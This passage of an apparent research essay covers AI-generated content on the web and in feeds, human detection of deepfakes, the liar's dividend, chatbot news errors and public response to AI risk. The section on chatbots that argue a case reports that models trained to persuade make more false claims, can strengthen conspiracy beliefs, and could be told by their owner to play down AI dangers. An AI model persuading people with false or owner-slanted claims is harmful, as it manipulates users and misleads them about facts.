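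Less is known about Instagram and Facebook. For *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality*, the European nonprofit AI Forensics labeled the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including ones about Donald Trump, the pope and health, on TikTok and Instagram in three European countries. It found that more than 80% of the AI content was photorealistic. Search results may differ from what people see in their feeds.

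Meta publishes a list of the most popular Facebook posts every quarter, which outsiders can examine. But according to its *Widely Viewed Content Report* for early 2026, these posts made up only a small fraction of what Americans saw, because each person's feed is different. The list therefore reveals very little about the typical feed.

Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, estimated that 41% of posts on LinkedIn, where most of the material is text, showed signs of AI generation (reported in Hutchinson, 2026, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*). These could include a new job announcement that someone asked a chatbot to polish, so the figure covers more than slop.

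Kapwing reports that TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but counting labels can miss much of the AI material on a platform. When journalists at Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, the platforms correctly labeled only 169. TikTok labeled only the videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs. In a second audit, Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

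If most generated posts lack labels, a count based on labels will be much too low. Viewers also get little help in recognizing what AI made.

### Web pages and newspaper articles

Researchers can measure generated text more carefully than video because they can download a random sample of pages and run the same detector on all of them. For the Pew study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) did this with 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, drawn from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages.

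Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages aren't a random subset. News sites are probably more likely to date their pages than plumbers' sites are, so the share for all new pages could be higher or lower.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and main detector as Pew but got much higher estimates. They estimated that 24% of pages across all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, their estimate was 33%, more than three times Pew's.

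Part of the difference comes from how the two teams handled the detector's mistakes. It sometimes flags human writing, and it sometimes misses AI writing. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error. Their statistical model is complicated, but the basic correction is simple:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

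Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector caught about 72% of fully generated English text in one set of tests. Correcting for both kinds of error raises Pew's 10% to (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%, which is still far below 33%.

Much of the rest may come from where each team set the threshold. The detector scores every page, and researchers decide how high a score counts as AI. In the second study it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with Pew's 1%, which suggests a more sensitive setting. Pew's setting may therefore have missed more pages with AI text, particularly those that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. If so, Pew's true detection rate was below 72%, and the corrected figure should be higher than 13%. The teams also prepared the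 text differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text.

Both teams found that the share is rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It can keep growing even if AI use stops increasing, because new pages gradually outnumber the ones from before ChatGPT.

As with video, AI's share of web pages differs from its share of what people read. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. In the least connected group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. On government sites, the share was 5.8%. Over the whole period since 2019, the most connected group held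 about 4% of the pages, but a reader who followed links at random would have spent 30% of her time there. Real people don't follow links at random, but they probably do visit sites like Wikipedia more often than the least connected sites.

Newspapers also publish generated text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit of 186,000 online articles from about 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram's detector classified about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated, with a higher share in small local papers. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 94% of the publishers hadn't disclosed AI use. Some flagged articles may have been written without AI, but the detector would have to be wrong about most of them to explain a figure that high.

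### Sora and Vibes

Ordinary feeds mix generated clips with other material. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Meta each tried a feed of only generated clips, which gave a rough test of whether people would choose such a feed.

OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September. Users typed a description and got a short video, which they could share in a feed like TikTok's. They could also let other users use their likeness. Videos from the first days included Jesus playing Minecraft, SpongeBob as a fascist and a dog driving a car, according to an NPR report quoted in Language Log's *The singularity of stupid*. The app was downloaded more than a million times in about a week and a half, reaching a million faster than ChatGPT did, and for a while it was the top free app in Apple's store.

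Monthly downloads of OpenAI's Sora app peaked at 3.2 million in November and fell to 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. One reason was that OpenAI had restricted videos of celebrities after complaints about deepfakes, which MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says made the app less appealing.

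Downloads count only new users, and Sora still averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would close the app anyway. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to Sora's use of computing power when every frontier AI company was short of it. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI set September 24 as the end date for developers' access, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

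Sora's closure is weaker evidence of low demand than it looks, because a feed that cost almost nothing to fill might have survived with the same audience. In the week after the announcement, weekly users of Kling, a Chinese video generator, rose 4% to 2.6 million, so at least some people still wanted to make AI videos. It is less clear whether they wanted to watch other people's.

Meta's feed, Vibes, opened inside the Meta AI app a few days before Sora launched. Tubefilter (2025) reported that the app's daily users rose from 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks. By November, Vibes itself had about 2 million daily users, including 702,000 in India and only 23,000 in Europe, where it had just launched, according to internal figures relayed by Social Media Today. That was about three times Sora's daily audience that month but, as Molla pointed out, tiny for Meta, whose apps had 3.5 billion daily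 users. Fewer than one in 1,700 of those users would have been watching Vibes.

In early 2026 Meta tested Vibes as a separate app, and said that people had made three times as much content with Meta AI in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* called the comparison a little misleading, since Vibes hadn't existed a year earlier. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* reported that Meta didn't give exact usage figures. In August, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* listed the app among Meta's experiments, alongside a new one with a feed of AI-generated mini-games.

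Neither Sora nor Vibes supports the prediction in *The Future Is Weird* that large numbers of people will soon choose to watch only generated media. Sora lost most of its novelty within four months, and Vibes stayed small even though Meta's other apps have an enormous audience. The audits of TikTok and YouTube suggest that generated media can spread differently, when people open an app for other reasons and the software mixes generated clips in with the rest. This matters more for displacement than the failure of a dedicated app does, because people see the clips without having to choose them.

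### Chatbots and search summaries as news sources

People also get generated media by asking for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), about six in ten people whose browsing Pew tracked for a month visited a search page with an AI summary. Browsing records are more reliable than asking people, since many don't notice the AI label. The records don't show how many people read the summary or were looking for news.

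Far fewer people deliberately used chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 7% of people across dozens of countries did so each week, and 15% of those under 25. Chatbot use in general has grown since, so the 2025 figure is probably too low for late 2026.

AI assistants often give flawed answers to questions about the news. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 such answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, and 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy.

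Newer models still made mistakes on questions with clear answers. NPR reported in November 2026 that a nonprofit had asked seven chatbots how and where to vote, and that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. The drop from the broadcasters' 45% to 14% doesn't measure progress, because the broadcasters also counted bad citations and asked about much messier subjects.

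Errors about AI itself could affect the perception gap directly. A model is trained on text collected up to some date, and it has no later information unless it searches the web. Suppose Ruth asks a model in November 2026 how well AI does on ARC-AGI-3. If its training text ends in March and it doesn't search the web, its answer might be that the best systems score below 1%, when the best standard score is 70.3%. The training text for the voice mode that Willison described ends in April 2024, so it would contain nothing about the test.

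We can infer from how models work that this can happen, but not how often it misleads people. Many chatbots now search the web when a question calls for recent facts, and a model can warn users if it detects that its information is old. The more common problem may be that Ruth never asks. A chatbot mostly answers the question it is given, so someone who wants help with a letter won't also learn about a proof in mathematics, as she might have by glancing at a newspaper.

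### What people hear about AI itself

Very little of the material in these audits is about AI. People who want to know what else AI can do mostly have to read or hear about it.

Pew's browsing study suggests that few people read about AI in any depth. Visits to detailed content about AI were relatively rare, even though many of the same people had come across an AI summary. The study covers one month in 2025 and doesn't include television or conversation, but its results fit the surveys, in which nearly everyone had heard of AI and far fewer had heard a lot about it.

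Journalists may also have told people too little about AI progress. At the end of 2024, Hashim wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most journalists greeted the idea of human-level AI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and treated it as a marketing stunt. He compared this with climate change, which in his view newsrooms took decades to cover properly after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988. Hashim works for an organization that funds reporting on AI, so he was well placed to see gaps in coverage but also had a reason to stress them. He didn't count articles, and coverage may have changed in the two years since he wrote.

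More coverage doesn't always make people better informed, because some of it makes AI look more capable than it is. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in early 2026. People set up agents that posted and replied to one another, and some seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control.

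Many of the posts were less independent than they looked. In a column for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the law researcher Michael Davis explained that people had told agents to act like humans, and had told some to do specific things such as make up a code. A reader who saw only the posts couldn't tell an agent's own idea from its owner's instruction. If Ruth had read that the machines were plotting in secret, she would have overestimated how much they were doing by themselves. She also would have learned nothing about what the same kind of agent could do in real programming, where AI was much more impressive.

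Davis also complained about recycled predictions. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would take over most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The business and technology press repeated the prediction in May. Someone who first read it then could easily have counted the 12 to 18 months from May instead of February, or mistaken an old forecast for a new development.

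But Davis's column could mislead readers about AI in the opposite direction, even if they were right that Moltbook was mostly puppetry. He suggested that systems like these might just be doing some things very fast, such as giving "statistically probable answers" to questions. That description would have given readers no reason to expect the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 to pass 70% six months later.

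Some of the news about AI is probably AI-generated too. In the newspaper audit, AI text was more common in some subjects, including technology. Articles the detector flagged were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims. AI may not account for the whole difference, since small papers that rely on it may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Either way, newspapers disclose so little of their AI use that readers usually can't tell which articles to check more carefully.

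## Experiments on what generated media do to knowledge and trust

Many experiments have tested whether people can recognize generated media, usually by showing them a mix of real and generated items and asking which are which. Far fewer have tested how generated media affects people's knowledge or their willingness to believe things that are real.

### Telling generated media from real

Most published results concern technology that is now old. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the margin of error included 50%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, got a similar 56.1% from 36 studies of faces. The literature search for *As good as chance* ended in October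 2024, before Google's Veo 3 or OpenAI's Sora 2 existed.

Newer tests better show how people do now. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 people on film, history and nature clips. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) had an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judge five-second silent clips of people speaking, including some from seven recent models. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged footage of crises and could also answer "uncertain".

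| | Generated clips recognized as generated | Real clips recognized as real |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% (43% for Veo 3) | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 71.9% |

The left column is informative only alongside the right one, because someone who saw no difference between real and generated clips would call both fake equally often. These volunteers called 52.6% of the generated clips fake and only 24% of the real ones, so they could often see a difference. Shykula and colleagues nevertheless call 52.6% barely above chance, and their paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The volunteers' success also depended heavily on the model. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine, but only 25.2% of those that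 LTX 2.3 made by animating the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost as often, so the subtitle is accurate for LTX 2.3.

The mix of clips in a feed matters too. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 clips Ruth sees are generated, and that she judges them as well as those volunteers did. She catches 105 of the generated clips and misses 95. She also calls 192 of the 800 real clips fake, so almost two thirds of her accusations are wrong. (She would probably accuse fewer clips if she expected fewer fakes, but then she would miss more of the generated ones.)

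Newer models don't always make more convincing fakes. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested whether 524 people could spot AI-generated faces. Before any training, people who judged one image at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, and about 78% of the time when they came from GPT-5, whose faces tended to look too polished. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that young adults identified about 85% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 as AI-generated. However, Guo and colleagues used the images as the models produced them, while someone trying to deceive people could generate many and post the most convincing one.

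Training helps people recognize generated images if it covers the flaws of the model that made them. After a short video and five practice questions about GPT-5's typical flaws, accuracy on single images rose from 82% to 94%. General training about several models left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 75%. Guo and colleagues found no significant decline among the 342 people who came back five months later. However, Ruth can't tell from a feed which model's flaws to look for.

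People also misjudge their own ability. When Xue and colleagues asked participants to rank themselves among 100 Americans, the average answer was 13 places too high. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People who used AI more, or rated their AI literacy higher, did better on the test but overrated themselves more.

This could widen the perception gap. The fakes Ruth catches come mostly from weaker models, and the ones she misses come mostly from stronger ones. If she judges AI video by the clips she recognizes, she is likely to underestimate it, and each one she catches may strengthen her belief that she can always tell. This is an inference from the detection results, since these studies measured whether people could spot generated media, not what they concluded about AI.

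### Doubt about genuine evidence

Suspicion doesn't necessarily stop people from learning. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), 365 Americans watched a seven-minute educational video about viruses with either the real presenter or a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the synthetic versions made the message less credible, but people learned about as much from it. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with crude tools. Nobody had a reason to argue about how viruses work, and doubt should matter more on subjects where someone benefits from it.

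An early British experiment tested whether a deepfake would reduce trust in news, using a well-known video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some of the 2,005 participants saw a short excerpt, and others saw the full video, which reveals the actor who supplied the voice. Only about 16% of all participants believed afterward that Obama had ever said it. But 35% to 37% of those who saw an excerpt were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

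The effect on trust was very small. Seeing an excerpt raised the share of unsure people by about 8.5 percentage points, and unsure people's trust was 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale, which together imply a fall of about 0.015 points. Every group saw a deepfake, so the experiment can't show whether an unexplained fake lowers trust or an explained one raises it. It also tested only one clip, and the effect of hundreds could be larger.

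Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the liar's dividend more directly in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and misleading, and claimed either that nobody can tell what is true anymore or that opponents were behind it. Others read no response.

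When participants read about the scandal, the false denials raised support for the politician, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In one of these, about 44% of people who read no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. When participants watched the scandal on video, the denials produced no significant gain in three of the four tests. In the fourth, in which the politician blamed opponents, support rose by 0.14 standard deviations. The denials generally didn't lower trust in the media. In another of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain in support.

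These experiments ended just as ChatGPT appeared, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, accompanied by an allegation that the politician had been drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership ability 1.42 points higher than those who read the apology, and the other's 1.06 points higher. They were also more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated.

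The result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, while Schiff and colleagues compared it with silence. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms the allegation, so much of the difference may come from the harm the apology did. A further analysis is consistent with this. The false claim raised ratings by 1.22 points overall, and belief that the video was fake accounted for only about 0.20 points of that, or a sixth. An experiment comparing a deepfake claim with silence, among people who have spent a year watching Sora and Veo clips, would be much more informative.

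The results on text may matter more than those on video for evidence about AI, because the public usually learns about an accident or a lapse at an AI company from written sources, such as a leaked memo, a former employee's post or a newspaper story. The results suggest that such reports are easier to dismiss than a video, and that they were already easy to dismiss before generated media became common. But all of the scandals in these experiments were about politicians, and people may believe an AI company's denial more or less readily than a politician's.

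### Warnings and labels

Some people already doubt real footage even when no one has falsely claimed it is fake. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers mistook real nature footage for AI-generated footage slightly more than half the time. In the test with crisis videos, participants judged real clips to be generated 22.8% of the time. Grohmann and colleagues also cite research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible.

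In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the choice of image barely changed how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many people mistook the real photograph for an AI image, and those who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behavior. They may be right, but they randomly assigned the images and not the beliefs, and people who already dislike an outlet may be quicker to call its photographs fake.

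Labels could spare people from guessing whether content is generated, but they also affect how people see unlabeled content. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Pawelczyk et al., 2026) found that a label makes generated content seem less authentic and nearby unlabeled items seem more authentic. This helps genuine items, but it might also make generated items that the platform failed to label more convincing. When Indicator's journalists tested five platforms, about two thirds of their generated posts went unlabeled.

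### Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*

Doubt about pictures in general can also send people to sources they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. A randomly chosen half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which the newspaper had generated with AI. The others had to say where similar pictures were taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the questions about places.

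Readers who took the AI quiz became about 0.3 standard deviations more worried about misinformation. They also trusted every outlet and platform in the survey a little less, including the SZ, whose score fell by 0.02 points from about 2.9 out of 3. Campante and colleagues estimated the fall across all outlets at 0.1 standard deviations in 2025, but it was about 0.05 in the July 2026 results.

Yet they used the SZ more. Among the roughly 6,000 readers whose browsing the researchers could follow, those who took the AI quiz made about 2.5% more visits to its pages over the next three days. The effect shrank over the following weeks. After five months, about 97% of the AI quiz group still subscribed, compared with about 96% of the others, so roughly a third fewer had canceled.

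Campante and colleagues use a model in which readers want accurate reports to explain how trust in a newspaper can fall while its use rises. Generated fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful newspaper catches some of them. Suppose fakes raise the number of false reports per 100 from 2 to 4 in the newspaper and from 20 to 35 in a feed. A reader should trust the newspaper less, since its errors have doubled. But choosing it over the feed now spares her 31 false reports in every 100, up from 18, so it is more worth paying for. If the newspaper caught no fakes, its advantage wouldn't grow, and the model predicts that demand for it would fall.

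This is the best evidence that doubt doesn't have to make people give up on news, but it comes from an unusual group. The extra visits came from people who already read the SZ heavily, and those who seldom read it showed no change. Somebody like Ruth, who subscribes to nothing, has no trusted newspaper to go back to. In a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, Campante and colleagues found no effect on concern or trust. A larger experiment on the same question, with about 100,000 subscribers of a German news outlet, is listed as completed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials.

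A smaller result of the study was that the quiz had no detectable effect on how much people read about AI afterwards. Readers opened about one article on the subject every 11 or 12 days, even though the quiz had just shown thousands of them that AI could make pictures they couldn't tell from photographs. They seem to have learned something about the reliability of pictures without becoming more curious about what else AI could do.

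### Leaving a feed or reordering it

Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,743 Facebook users, paying a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who left knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if feeds crowd out news. They also gained about an hour a day, and their political views became less polarized.

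A larger experiment before the 2020 election, also led by Allcott, had similar but weaker results. Nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users took part, and some deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall measure of knowledge. More detailed analyses suggested that people who left knew less about general news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online.

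These results count against the simplest version of the displacement argument. Facebook took up an hour a day, and people still knew more about the news with it than without it, presumably because friends and publishers posted news there. However, Facebook in 2018 was a different product from a video feed in 2026. Both experiments also removed everything on the platform, so we can't infer from them what would happen if only the generated videos disappeared.

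Experiments that reorder a feed come closer to that question. In autumn 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but after three months their political knowledge hadn't changed significantly. In the earlier example, switching off the formula that put the dog above the mathematics news might show Ruth the news without teaching her anything. An effect on knowledge is hard to detect during an election campaign, because people get political news from so many sources. That is mostly not true of AI news, so the feed could matter more for it.

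During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people. After 10 days, participants who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, so outsiders could test other changes to a feed in the same way.

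### Chatbots that argue a case

Talking with a chatbot has larger and better-documented effects on opinion than anything in a feed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the biggest experiments in 2025, in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a well-chosen instruction made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less, which counts against the fear that chatbots will change minds mainly by knowing their users well.

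The most persuasive models were those that packed a conversation with factual claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make more of their claims false. A model that has to make many factual claims may run out of true ones, so this doesn't prove that false claims are more persuasive. But anyone who trains a chatbot to persuade without also checking its claims should expect it to become less truthful.

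Chatbots can also move voters. In 2025 experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Earlier research found that conversations with GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a chatbot can also strengthen such beliefs, which it measured on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation.

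All of these participants agreed to talk with a chatbot about a topic the researchers had chosen, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. Ruth never asks a chatbot about AI risk, but these experiments suggest that a few minutes of doing so could change her mind more than months of scrolling. An honest chatbot could explain to her what models can now do, but one that its owner had instructed to play down the dangers could probably persuade her just as well. The models in these experiments are also weaker than those on sale today.

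### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested whether a feed full of generated media leaves people knowing less about AI progress. The nearest experiments measured other outcomes. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), for example, had people use AI writing tools in three 10-minute online discussions, then asked about their experience and the quality of the posts. The deepfake studies measure belief and trust, and the deactivation studies measure knowledge of political news.

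A good test would change people's real feeds for about three months, perhaps with software like Piccardi's, and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- The first group keeps its usual feed.
- The second group's feed has no generated clips, and the platform's next choices fill the gaps.
- The third group sees generated clips with a label that names the model and its release date.
- The fourth group sees news reports about AI in place of some of its clips.

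Filling the gaps with the platform's next choices is important because the question is what people would see if AI had made none of the clips. If the researchers filled the gaps with news, they would be testing the benefits of news instead.

Everyone would take a factual test on what AI can do before and after the experiment, and would also answer questions about what they expect from AI, which serious risks they have heard of and how often they think about the subject. If the second group learned no more than the first, that would mean generated clips were not keeping people from learning about AI progress, at least over three months. If only the fourth group learned more, the problem would be a lack of news about AI. If the third group improved, that would mean generated clips can teach people about AI once they know what they are looking at.

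The experiment would have to be large, because effects in this field are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in all. The test at the start would reduce that number, by about half if people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7.

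Finding the generated clips would be harder. If the software missed three in every ten, the measured effect might be 30% smaller than the true one, and the researchers would need about twice as many people to detect it. They would also have to update the test's answers as models improved. Three months might be too short to detect a slow change in people's tastes.

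## Whether an informed public responds to risk

Someone who learned exactly what frontier models can do might still do nothing about it, because people sometimes ignore dangers they can see. Officials also sometimes act on dangers that most voters have never heard of. The last step of the claim assumes that ignorance stops the public from responding to AI risks, and that may not be true.

### The smoke-filled room

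Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) on a psychology experiment from 1968. Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room while smoke poured in. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. If each student had behaved as they would alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

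Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting. The others look calm for the same reason, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge: everyone knows there is an alarm and knows that everyone else knows. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people still walk out because nobody will laugh at them for it.

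Yudkowsky argues that nothing will play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people can always explain an AI achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than many had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can miss it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed AGI was very far away, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two answered.

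Events since 2017 mostly fit this part of his argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at Go and creating art, and notes that AI achieved them without convincing most people that AGI was near. It also suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI reached that standard in 2025, and the following spring the median outside expert still put AGI at 2050. However, it was reasonable to ignore some of these signs, since a chess computer wasn't close to general intelligence.

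Katja Grace's *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but disputes that they need an alarm. Even fire alarms don't reliably work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily when someone in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, giving them a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgment, or having an authority behind them.

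In Grace's account, concern usually builds gradually. In a possible fire, one person asks whether anyone else smells something, another goes to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. A few scientists who worried about recombinant DNA experiments got a conference on the subject, even though colleagues opposed them until the end. Concern about the ozone layer also began with a few people, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. These examples show that people can respond without an alarm, but not how often they do, because Grace listed cases that came to mind, and dangers that everyone ignored are less likely to come to mind.

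If Yudkowsky is right, someone who waits for a clear signal will wait too long, whereas if Grace is right, each new piece of evidence and each person who speaks up makes a response somewhat more likely. Grace also suggests giving people reasons to act that don't make them look afraid. For example, a man who would feel silly warning his neighbors about runaway AI can object to a data center because of his electricity bill. Rules written in advance could also spare managers from having to be the first to look frightened, such as a law requiring companies to stop training a model after a certain test result.

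All the students in the smoke experiment could see the smoke, but knowing about a danger wasn't enough to make them act. Voters, unlike those students, act in secret and can see from published polls that many other people are worried. Embarrassment is probably a bigger obstacle for people who would have to speak first in front of colleagues, such as engineers and legislators. Yudkowsky was mainly writing for that kind of audience, since he was arguing with people who wanted to put off work on AI safety.

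### Concern that rises and fades

A public that responds to a risk may not keep responding. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American attention to social problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". At first a problem worries only experts and interest groups. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. Next they discover that a solution would cost a lot and take away something many of them enjoy. Some get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually attracting attention. The old one, still largely unsolved, returns to the news now and then.

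Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, was caused by arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and wasn't exciting in itself. AI partly fits, since few people have suffered serious harm from it so far and about half of American adults use chatbots. But AI is much more newsworthy than poverty or bad public transportation, and new models and accidents could restart the cycle several times. The worst risks would also affect everyone, although that may not hold people's attention before anything has happened.

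Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organization. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five areas the paper compared, including defense and welfare, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

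The 66% probably overstates the lasting effect. The records for the 1930s cover less than seven years, so the period before a peak in the 1940s looks quieter than it was. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but isn't among the five, had 16 changes in the 1930s and averaged about 16 per decade after the peak. A new agency may also achieve very little. Still, Downs noted that organizations founded during a burst of concern usually outlive it. If public alarm about AI lasted only six months but left behind an agency with a budget and inspectors, the later loss of interest would matter much less.

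### News coverage and disaster relief

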